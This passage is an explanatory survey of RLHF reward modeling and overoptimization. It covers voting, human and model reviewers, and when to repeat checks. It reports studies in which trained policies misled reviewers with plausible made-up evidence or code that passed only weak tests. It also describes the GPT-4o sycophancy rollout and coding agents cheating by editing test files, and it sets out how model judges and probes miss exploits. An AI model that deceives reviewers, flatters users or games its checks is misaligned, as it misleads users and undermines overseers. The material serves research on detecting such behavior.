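Later work refines the idea. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that preference pairs alone can't determine both the means and the variances. For example, doubling every average difference and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The method therefore adds coarse labels such as good, normal and bad. These labels come from other reward models or language-model judges, so they may carry those models' errors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings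 often form separate clusters instead of scattering around one average. A model with a single mean and variance can't represent two opposed groups, so this method predicts the whole distribution.

Keeping conflicting labels can also cause problems. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, which a policy could then exploit. Stating the preference behind each pair can help avoid the conflict. Some researchers model individual reviewers instead, but *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found across 46 datasets that such models do worse on people who disagree with the others, and a majority vote already leaves out those people's views.

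Discarding split labels isn't clearly better than keeping them. OpenAI found that filtering the summarisation data generally made reward models less accurate, and that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, links majority labels to models that are overconfident on contested posts, but acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one annotator misreading the post.

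How to handle a disagreement also depends on whose judgment the labels represent. In one approach, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls extension, reviewers apply the developers' own standards, so the team should settle a disagreement by ruling on which label follows the guidelines. If the labels are meant to represent a public with differing tastes, a ruling would erase the differences the team set out to measure.

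### What a majority vote adds

The case for voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out. If reviewers are equally accurate, more often right than wrong, and make independent errors, the majority of a larger odd-numbered group is right more often. When each of three reviewers is right 73% of the time, their majority is right with probability

0.73³ + 3 · 0.73² · 0.27 = 0.82

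For five reviewers, the figure is 87%. (Being right 73% of the time is different from agreeing 73% of the time. Two independent reviewers who were each right 73% of the time would agree on only 61% of pairs.)

In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and the labellers' errors were independent, agreement would have risen to 81%, but the researchers disagreed with one another, so they were sometimes wrong. If labellers and researchers were each right 83% of the time, with independent errors, a single labeller would agree with a researcher 72% of the time and a majority of three 78% of the time. The small gain is therefore compatible with independent errors, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the labellers and researchers shared.

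A majority vote can also distort the reward-gap check. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often a person will choose an output, not how often a group will. Suppose it predicts 88% for a set of pairs, but people choose the current policy's output only 73% of the time on each of them. Individual votes show the 15-point shortfall, but if the team records only the majority of five votes on each pair, the human win rate becomes 87% and the shortfall almost disappears. For this check, a 2–1 vote should count as two thirds of a win. For a factual item in the adversarial set, the team needs one verdict, which is better taken from an expert with evidence than from a vote.

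Shared errors remove most of the gain from voting. Suppose an exploit appears in 20% of pairs and misleads each reviewer 80% of the time, while reviewers are right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 73% of the time overall:

| Reviewers voting | Correct if all errors are independent | Correct with the shared exploit | Correct on the exploit pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
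| 1 | 73% | 73% | 20% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% | 10% |
| 5 | 87% | 79% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Overall accuracy can't rise above 80%, and adding reviewers makes the verdict less accurate on the exploit pairs. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, with enough voters, the majority is wrong on any item where a single voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much accuracy a panel of nine language-model judges loses because their errors are correlated. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items in one dataset, but would have been right on about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli found the models' votes equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. However, the correct answer in these datasets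 is the majority choice of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

Reviewers who share errors also disagree less often. In a simulation of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found at least two votes on each side in about 95% of cases when errors were independent, but in 63% when they were strongly correlated. All 14 advisers were wrong in 1.5% of the correlated cases, which would almost never happen with independent errors. A review that starts only when votes split would miss those cases, so the expert should also check a random sample of unanimous votes on high-reward outputs.

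## When reviewers prefer the exploit

A human comparison catches an exploit only if reviewers choose the output less often than its reward-model score predicts. But the reward model was itself trained on human preferences. If people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or enjoy being flattered, the reward model probably has the same weakness, and training will push the policy to exploit it. Reviewers will then choose the high-scoring output about as often as the scores predict, so the comparison won't reveal the exploit.

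### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. (A different team studied whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results.) In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

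For reading, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another against one based on people's verdicts on such arguments. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing the problem's two simplest tests, to imitate the reviewers, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes and could run the code.

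| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any row. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so it shows that the wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the second row, reviewers made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

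Reviewers took as much care with the trained policy's outputs as with the starting policy's. Readers used the full three minutes for both, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained policy's made-up evidence was more plausible, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reviewer approved one of these even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's real tests. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the reviewer rejected it because it failed the first test they wrote.

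Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. According to their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the policy usually could not have known the right answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. When they reran the original setup, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

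They then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a model that could read it, and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy now rose along with the proxy reward. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training. The missing story therefore can't fully explain the original decline, and the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must matter too.

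The original researchers reply that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates the situation of people who have no time to check a long source. Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the repaired setup. The programming result has held up better. About 30% of its problem descriptions were also cut off, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

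The claim that still holds is narrower than the 2024 paper's title. When neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, training can produce outputs that mislead attentive people who have the facts in front of them. Many reward models score answers without any source to check them against, so a team should find out whether its own does.

### People rate accuracy and agreement differently

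Later studies that don't rely on that code support the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the same benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than another model's, in both hypothetical situations and live conversations.

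In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four assistants by giving one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the assistant told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the default assistant 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one of the assistants to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the most accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

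But raters did not score the sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the default one. In this study, people penalised disagreement more clearly than they rewarded flattery. They also had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because the accuracy figures came from a benchmark and the policy questions had no correct answer. A team that compared the default and the most sycophantic assistants on satisfaction alone would probably have found no clear difference, although one was right seven times as often under pressure.

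### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they can favor agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

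Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. So did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

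OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the numbers, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a human comparison, and it failed because its judges were the same kind of people whose ratings had trained the model, and they gave the same kind of quick approval. A larger test would only have shown with more confidence that users liked the update. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Paid reviewers might have done somewhat better, since flattery is probably easier to recognize when it is aimed at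 someone else.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations, planned an optional early test phase for some releases, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It did not report how often testers have bad impressions of models that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell from this case how many good updates the rule would delay. Teams can make testers' impressions easier to act on by asking them to name the feature that bothers them and then writing adversarial pairs that isolate it.

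### Mixing in tasks with known answers

A team can add tasks with known answers to measure how often wrong outputs fool its reviewers. It needs to score reviewers separately on the wrong outputs, because a reviewer who approves everything is still 80% accurate when 20% of the outputs contain an error.

Planted errors are useful but may not resemble the errors that training produces. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, and were generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on error-free ones. In the study's statistical model, however, the baseline chance of an accurate response was higher on the tasks with errors, so the size of the problem is unclear.

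It is better to use the current policy's own mistakes. The team has the policy answer prompts that have checkable answers, such as math problems, programs with full test suites or questions about a supplied text, and mixes the wrong answers in among the ordinary reviews. A fixed collection of old mistakes would not have revealed the problem in the 2024 study, because the reviewers had not changed. In the first setup, they still approved about 47% of the starting policy's wrong answers, but they approved 70% of the trained policy's. By the sample-size formula for comparisons, about 34 wrong answers from the current policy are enough to distinguish a 70% approval rate from a known earlier rate of 47%.

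These rates also help to interpret overall approval. If reviewers approve a share t of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, and a share a of all outputs, then

share correct = (a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose t is 80%, half of the policy's answers are correct both before and after training, and f rises from 47% to 70%. Approval rises from 63.5% to 75% although the policy has not improved. The formula gives 50% correct in both cases. But the denominator shrinks from 0.33 to 0.10, so small errors in a change the estimate much more, and the team needs about nine times as many reviews for an equally precise estimate. If reviewers approve wrong outputs as often as correct ones, the denominator is zero and the formula can't give an estimate, however many reviews the team collects.

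This method measures only the mistakes a team can check. A policy may be misleading about medicine but not math, so the prompts should cover the subjects people use it for.

### More time, sources and experts

Giving reviewers more time could plausibly prevent some of these errors. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could answer the questions. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 750 words in three minutes, but the average passage has roughly 3,750 words and takes 15 minutes to read once. A team would not have time to do that for every pair, but it could for a few dozen pairs with high rewards. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare reviewers of different ability, so we don't know how much more time or more able reviewers would have helped.

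Reviewers also need a reference to check against. They can test a program with a suite that the policy did not see in training, or search a legal database to catch an invented law. Without such a reference, extra time may only give them longer to read a persuasive argument.

Experts can supply part of the reference from memory and are quicker to see what needs checking. They can still be misled, as were reviewers in the programming task, who were experienced Python programmers, some with a background in competitive programming.

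### Critiques written by a model

Another way to help reviewers is to have a second language model point out possible faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". However, they sometimes described bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

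For exploits, the assistant's average benefit to reviewers matters less than the result when it is wrong, because an output that fools the reward model may fool the assistant too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports separate results for when the assistant was right and when it was wrong, using 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Showing people the assistant's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where it was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and participants adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

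In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse on the examples it got wrong than raters with no help. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts seemed to prevent this. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court default judgments (rulings against a party who never responded) caught most of the assistant's mistakes and generally outperformed both the assistant and unassisted people, though some still followed wrong advice. One possible reason they did better than the raters in the first study is that a reviewer can check each requirement against the case file.

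The team could use critiques to show reviewers where to look, without telling them which output is better. For example, a critique can quote a sentence from an output and name the source to check it against. Reviewers should record a first choice before they read the critique. If critiques lead reviewers to change many correct first choices on tasks with known answers, the team should stop using them.

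### Models as first readers

Models can also read every output and pass the suspicious ones to people. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, tested this on coding agents. The agents worked on 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests, so they could cheat by copying the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. The researchers compared model judges with held-out tests, which the agents could not see. A program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one was suspect.

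Nine of the problems had unclear instructions or faulty tests. On the other 145, two of the seven model judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors on the programs by Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The breakdown by test results implies that held-out tests flagged only two of the four clear cheats in those programs and wrongly flagged three honest solutions. The other two cheats failed the visible tests, so a method that checks only passing programs would have missed them. On the nine flawed problems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each raised two false alarms and missed two cheats.

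This is not strong evidence, for two reasons. Only 12 of the 308 programs were true cases, so a judge that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of such cases in general. People mainly reviewed programs that a judge or test had flagged, and they spot-checked only some of the rest, so a cheat that no method flagged would usually be counted as honest work.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, offer a much larger test. They combined eleven public datasets of exploits and honest outputs and had six models rate 5,021 examples for suspicion. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest output, so guessing gives 0.5. The detection rates below are estimates from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, assuming that about half of the examples were exploits:

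| Model | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (one dataset missing) | 0.960 | 9.4% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 86% |

Exploits are usually much rarer in training than in this test, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how much work a detector saves. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs contain an exploit. Gemini would flag about 89 of those 100, plus 218 honest outputs, so 29% of the outputs it flagged would contain an exploit. Reviewers who checked 307 random outputs instead would find about three exploits. GPT-5 Nano would catch nearly as many exploits as Gemini but raise 3,500 false alarms.

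Detection also depends on the type of exploit. The four best models with complete results were right on 98% to 100% of examples in which a policy rewrote the code that graded it, and on 91% to 95% of examples involving superficial style. They were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the other datasets. Those two differ from the others in many ways, so length alone may not explain the gap.

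For a team using a reward model, even the style result is probably too optimistic. The prompts in the test's largest dataset state how the output will be scored, so a judge can see what the policy could exploit. One prompt, for example, asks for a recommendation letter and says it will be graded partly on its number of positive words. Nobody can write a prompt like this for an ordinary reward model, because nobody has a full list of what it overrates. The main test also leaves out sycophancy, which appears only in the multiple-choice part of the benchmark. Larger models than these six may do better, but the same two problems would apply to their results.

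### How model judges go wrong

Model judges can be fooled in much the same way as reward models, as Llama 405B was in one of the Adv-RM attacks. Probes, which are detectors that use a model's internal activations, can also fail. One probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the policy in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

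Training a detector on known exploits doesn't reliably solve this. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC improved on five of the six held-out datasets but fell by 0.14 on the other. After training on open-ended examples, it scored 0.997 on new examples of that kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, where it had scored 0.587 before fine-tuning. Removing the policy's written reasoning from the transcripts helped the small model but hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, so a team has to test its judge with the same model and input format it will use in practice.

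Judges may also favor models related to themselves. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges prefer their own writing, partly because it is familiar, and prefer models trained on data from related models. In Wang and colleagues' own testbed, reward models' preference for their own family hardly changed as best-of-n selection grew stronger. Reinforcement learning exploited related and unrelated reward models about equally, with a capture index that averaged 0.54 when the policy and reward model came from the same family and 0.52 when they did not.

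A constant preference of this kind largely cancels out when a judge compares two checkpoints of the same policy, but not when it compares that policy with a model from another family. A judge from a family unrelated to both the policy and the reward model is safer.

### The exploits that people still catch

People are most reliable when the fault is visible in the output. They rejected most of the Adv-RM outputs that repeated the prompt, contained gibberish or lacked punctuation. They should also notice when an answer contradicts itself or explains how to look up a fact instead of giving it.

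Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people an assistant's responses to conflicts at work or in private life, written at five levels from critical to gushing. People noticed the increase in flattery, most clearly between polite support and strong praise. Their trust in the assistant was highest for neutral or mildly supportive responses and fell when praise became excessive. Four model judges ranked the five levels in the same order as people did but used the rating scale differently, so a threshold based on one group's ratings would not suit the other.

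Mild flattery is harder to catch because people trusted mildly supportive responses more than critical ones. A policy that becomes only mildly flattering would do well in human comparisons, even when the user needed to hear criticism. People were also more forgiving of flattery in private conflicts, and in relationship disputes they found the most extreme flattery warmer than the next most extreme level. Reviewers can judge such cases better when the prompt has a known right answer, for example when the user is clearly mistaken.

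Reviewers can catch invented sources, selective quotation and programs that fail only on unusual inputs if they have the source or the full tests, and enough time to use them. Without these, they may well prefer the exploit in a three-minute comparison. When there is no reference to check and even experts are unsure, a high win rate shows only that people like the output.

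## How often to repeat human comparisons, and what to do when one fails

A human comparison describes the policy at one checkpoint, and its result applies less and less as training changes the policy. The risk of exploitation depends on how far training has moved the policy, not on how many days have passed, although scheduling comparisons on fixed dates makes it easy to book reviewers.

### Why dates are a poor guide

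A training run can be so short that a weekly check would usually miss it. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, reinforcement learning on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds per step and lasted 200 to 400 steps, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours.

KL divergence is a better measure of progress than time, but equal steps in KL don't bring equal gains in reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues found that proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They suggest this is because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so a small change of size δ raises it in proportion to δ², while reward has no minimum there and rises in proportion to δ. If a policy following this pattern gains 0.6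 points of reward over the first nat, it should gain another 0.6 by 4 nats and another 0.6 by 9. Checks at equal steps in reward would then come at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats.

The risk doesn't grow at a constant rate either. When Bai and colleagues split their preference data between two reward models, the models' scores diverged only after about 150,000 training samples. A check at 100,000 samples would have revealed little about the policy at 200,000. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, so 150,000 isn't a general limit.

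### Three rules for timing the next check

| Rule | The team runs a check when | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A set number of days has passed | Everything that happens in a short run |
| Distance | √KL or proxy reward has risen by a set amount since the last check | New kinds of prompts, changes in the reviewers, and exploits that need only a small change in the policy |
| Alarm | Reward models disagree on more outputs, or tests for known exploits get worse | Exploits that every reward model overrates and no test covers |

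With a distance rule based on proxy reward, the team can use the rise in reward to predict how strongly people should prefer the new checkpoint. If each of its outputs scores 1 point above the last accepted checkpoint's output, people should prefer the new one 73% of the time. About 30 comparisons are usually enough to distinguish that from no preference. After a rise of half a point, the team needs about 125 comparisons, and after a quarter of a point about 500. Checking every quarter point would therefore take about 2,000 comparisons over a 1-point rise, compared with 30 for a single check at the end. Waiting for a larger rise reduces the number of comparisons needed but gives exploits more time to develop.

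The harm from that delay depends on how fast quality falls. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, going 25% past the best distance loses only 3% of the gain. But in Fu and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on raw scores ended up winning almost no comparisons with its starting policy. A team that doesn't know which pattern to expect should begin with short intervals between comparisons.

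Alarms need no reviewers until they go off. The share of flagged outputs works well as an alarm, but accuracy on an adversarial set is useful only after the team retrains the reward model or adds new cases. A reward model that stays fixed during a run gives a fixed set of outputs the same scores at every step, so its accuracy on them can't get worse. During a run, the team can have the current policy answer the probe prompts, such as questions about nonexistent laws, and count how often the exploit appears.

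An alarm can be a reason to check early, but the lack of one is not a reason to skip a check, because all the reward models may share an error. Scheduled dates are still useful for limiting the time between checks, since reviewers and prompts can change even when the policy hardly does. A team can combine these rules and run a check as soon as any of them is triggered.

### How developers have scheduled their rounds

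OpenAI tried the most frequent schedule early on. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people labelled the current policy's outputs throughout training. The number of labels that the team required before output n was

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N the final number, and T the 2 million outputs in a run. If labels fell behind, training paused. Halfway through a run, the team already had 75% of the additional labels. It retrained the reward model 19 times at equal steps in the number of labels, so about half of the retraining took place in the first 29% of the run. This schedule concentrated labelling in the period when the researchers expected to learn most from it, whereas a schedule for catching overoptimisation also needs checks late in the run.

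The researchers compared continuous labelling with collecting the same number of labels before training. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the continuously labelled policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. For summaries of news articles, they preferred it 65% of the time. The two methods did equally well when the task was only to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. Differences between runs make the summary results uncertain. For Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained with 30,000.

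Frequent labelling did not stop labellers from choosing summaries that differed from what the researchers wanted. The policy trained on news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labellers preferred model summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. They also say that continuous collection made quality control harder, because the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's choices by the time they identified that person. They concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while training on each batch.

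Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked roughly this way in 2022. For about five weeks, they updated their models roughly weekly and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on the new policies' outputs. In each round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and then trained a new policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they showed crowdworkers outputs from several checkpoints and rounds at once, which also let them compare the checkpoints.

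To test whether the new data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies using datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only outputs from the original model. The other was an even mix of those outputs, the best of several samples, and outputs from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mix. Even so, the weekly policies' Elo scores did not match the reward models' predictions, so human comparisons were still needed despite the weekly updates. New data also became harder to learn from. The final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the original model but only 67% of those from the weekly policies.

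Meta also collected labels weekly for Llama 2, over a million comparisons in all, and trained five successive versions with RLHF. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The developers used their latest reward models to choose between candidate models within a version, and ran separate human evaluations only for major versions. They also scored outputs with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data, and found no sign that the two were diverging. They suggest that regular updates may have prevented divergence. However, the second model was only partly independent, because they had also used public preference data to train their main reward models.

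*Llama 2* describes a way to compare versions with almost no extra labelling. In the next labelling round, annotators choose between outputs from the new model and the previous one. Their choices are used both as training data and to check for regressions. The drawback is that the result arrives only after the new version has finished training.

Few developers have published comparable detail since then, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a chat model in production. People preferred new versions to their immediate predecessors only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Reliably telling 52.5% from an even split would take about 3,100 comparisons. Comparisons with a fixed baseline showed the progress more clearly, as the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. That is a gain of 0.36 points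 on the Bradley-Terry scale over four versions, enough for each version to beat the last about 52% of the time.

Version 12 did worse, which *CharacterFlywheel* attributes to overfitting to the reward model. A sharp divergence between two reward signals, one based on internal traffic and one on user traffic, gave a useful warning. Training had fitted the policy to the user traffic behind the reward model rather than to conversations in general. The same kind of check had given no warning three years earlier, when Meta's second reward model showed no such divergence.

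### Reward models that update continuously

Repeated rounds take time and money (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024), so some researchers update the reward model during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the policy as each new set of choices arrives. Their reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps them select the most informative outputs to label. With Google's Gemma models, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They expect a thousandfold saving at 1 million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

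Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons keeps it closer to the policy's current outputs, but makes scores from different dates harder to compare. If the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.5 while the reward model is changing, the policy may have improved, or the new reward model may give higher scores to the same outputs. A team can distinguish these effects by keeping a frozen copy of the reward model and rescoring a fixed set of outputs with each new version. The team also needs to keep some comparisons out of the training data.

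*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses no new human labels. At every training step, the method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of the reward model. On a standard dialogue test, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training algorithm without it. For each prompt, the update treats the output the reward model scored highest as better and the one it scored lowest as worse. If the reward model overrates an exploit, the update can reinforce that mistake. The method may reduce errors caused by changes in the policy, but it adds no new information about what people prefer.

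### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report the most detailed test of repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they labelled pairs of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 prompts, trained a proxy on them and optimised a policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup with eight different random seeds.

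In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting policy. When the researchers restarted from the starting policy each round, gold reward stayed positive at such distances in later rounds. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, mostly in the first three, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards grew further apart again at high KL, even when their averages were fairly close.

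Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the preference data:

- Training the reward model on all the data so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.
- Training on an equal sample from each round, with the total kept at the size of one round, did slightly better than using only the latest data.
- Training on the latest data alone did worst, but still much better than stopping after one round.

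By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. The equal-sized sample did only slightly better than the latest data, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more comparisons. Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone, while with 160 million parameters, taking the average or minimum of their scores came close to pooling.

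Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, and continuing from the previous round's final policy was the least robust. Policies carried over between rounds overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward staying at or below zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. If a policy writes nearly the same output every time, reinforcement learning has few better outputs to reinforce.

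They also tried a compromise, in which the weights for the next round were

(1 − η) · (weights at the start of the previous round) + η · (weights at its end)

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the final policy. A smaller η moves the policy part of the way back. On average, results with this approach improved from round to round, particularly with the larger reward model, but it could not recover the most overoptimised runs.

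Continuing from an earlier policy can also hide how far training has gone. In these experiments, the KL penalty measured the distance from the policy at the start of each round, while the distance from the original policy kept growing. A team that uses a distance rule should therefore measure from the original policy.

The results probably overstate the damage a careful team would face, since each round ran for its full 6,000 steps even when quality fell. But human labels would be less consistent than those from a gold reward model, which could make recovery harder. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the advice to pool the data and restart matches what Bai and colleagues did with much larger models and real people.

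### After a failed check

A failed check may be a false alarm, so the team should pause the run and repeat the comparison with new prompts. Ten reviewers can judge 100 pairs in under an hour, so a pause wastes less time than training for another day on bad rewards.

Somebody must also be able to stop a run between checks. During OpenAI's 2019 experiments, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests letting any labeller halt training, just as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling an Andon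 cord.

If the second comparison also fails, the team goes back to the last accepted checkpoint and looks for the point where quality began to fall. With seven saved checkpoints between the last pass and the failure, it can test the middle one, then keep testing the middle of the remaining half. Three comparisons are enough to find the first bad checkpoint, as long as quality did not recover in between.

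A comparison can fail for reasons other than the reward model. Version 3 of Llama 2's chat model was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the developers noticed by reading its outputs. They had trained it only on the best outputs from version 2, and some of its abilities had weakened. Adding top outputs from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem. The team should therefore read the failed pairs and check the training data and code before it pays for new labels.

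If people reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, the team needs labels for those outputs. It should collect pairs from several checkpoints before and after human preference for the outputs declined, so that the reward model also learns how the exploit develops. If the reviewers prefer the exploit, more of their labels would reinforce it, so experts with reference material have to judge the pairs instead.

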